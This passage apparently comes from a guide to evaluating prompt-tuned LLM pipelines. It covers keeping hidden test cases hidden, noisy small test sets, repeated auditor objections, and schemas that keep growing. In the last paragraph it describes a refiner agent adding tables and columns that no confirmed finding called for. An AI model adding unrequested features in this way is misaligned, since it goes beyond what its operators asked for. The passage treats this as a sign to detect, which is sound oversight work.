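The same pattern can appear over weeks as the team edits its prompts. Wahi's system issues a warning whenever the pass rate rises on the cases used for tuning but not on the hidden ones. In its largest test, both rates rose, by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones, which suggests a real improvement. Most of its other hidden sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case moved the rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi therefore uses those results to flag possible problems, not to measure improvement.

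The people tuning the prompts should see only the overall hidden pass rate. Once they read an individual failure and respond to it, that document belongs in the tuning set, and the team needs to replace it.

Repeated objections are another warning sign. Code can count how often a finding names the same column and requirement as an earlier one. If the refiner reported a repair, either the repair failed or the auditor didn't recognise it. If the refiner contested the finding, the requirement is probably unclear, and the client should clarify it.

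Schemas that grow every round also need attention. Some growth is legitimate, because adding a missing table fixes a real defect. But if many of the added tables and columns don't address a confirmed finding, the refiner is adding features nobody requested, and its instructions need tightening.
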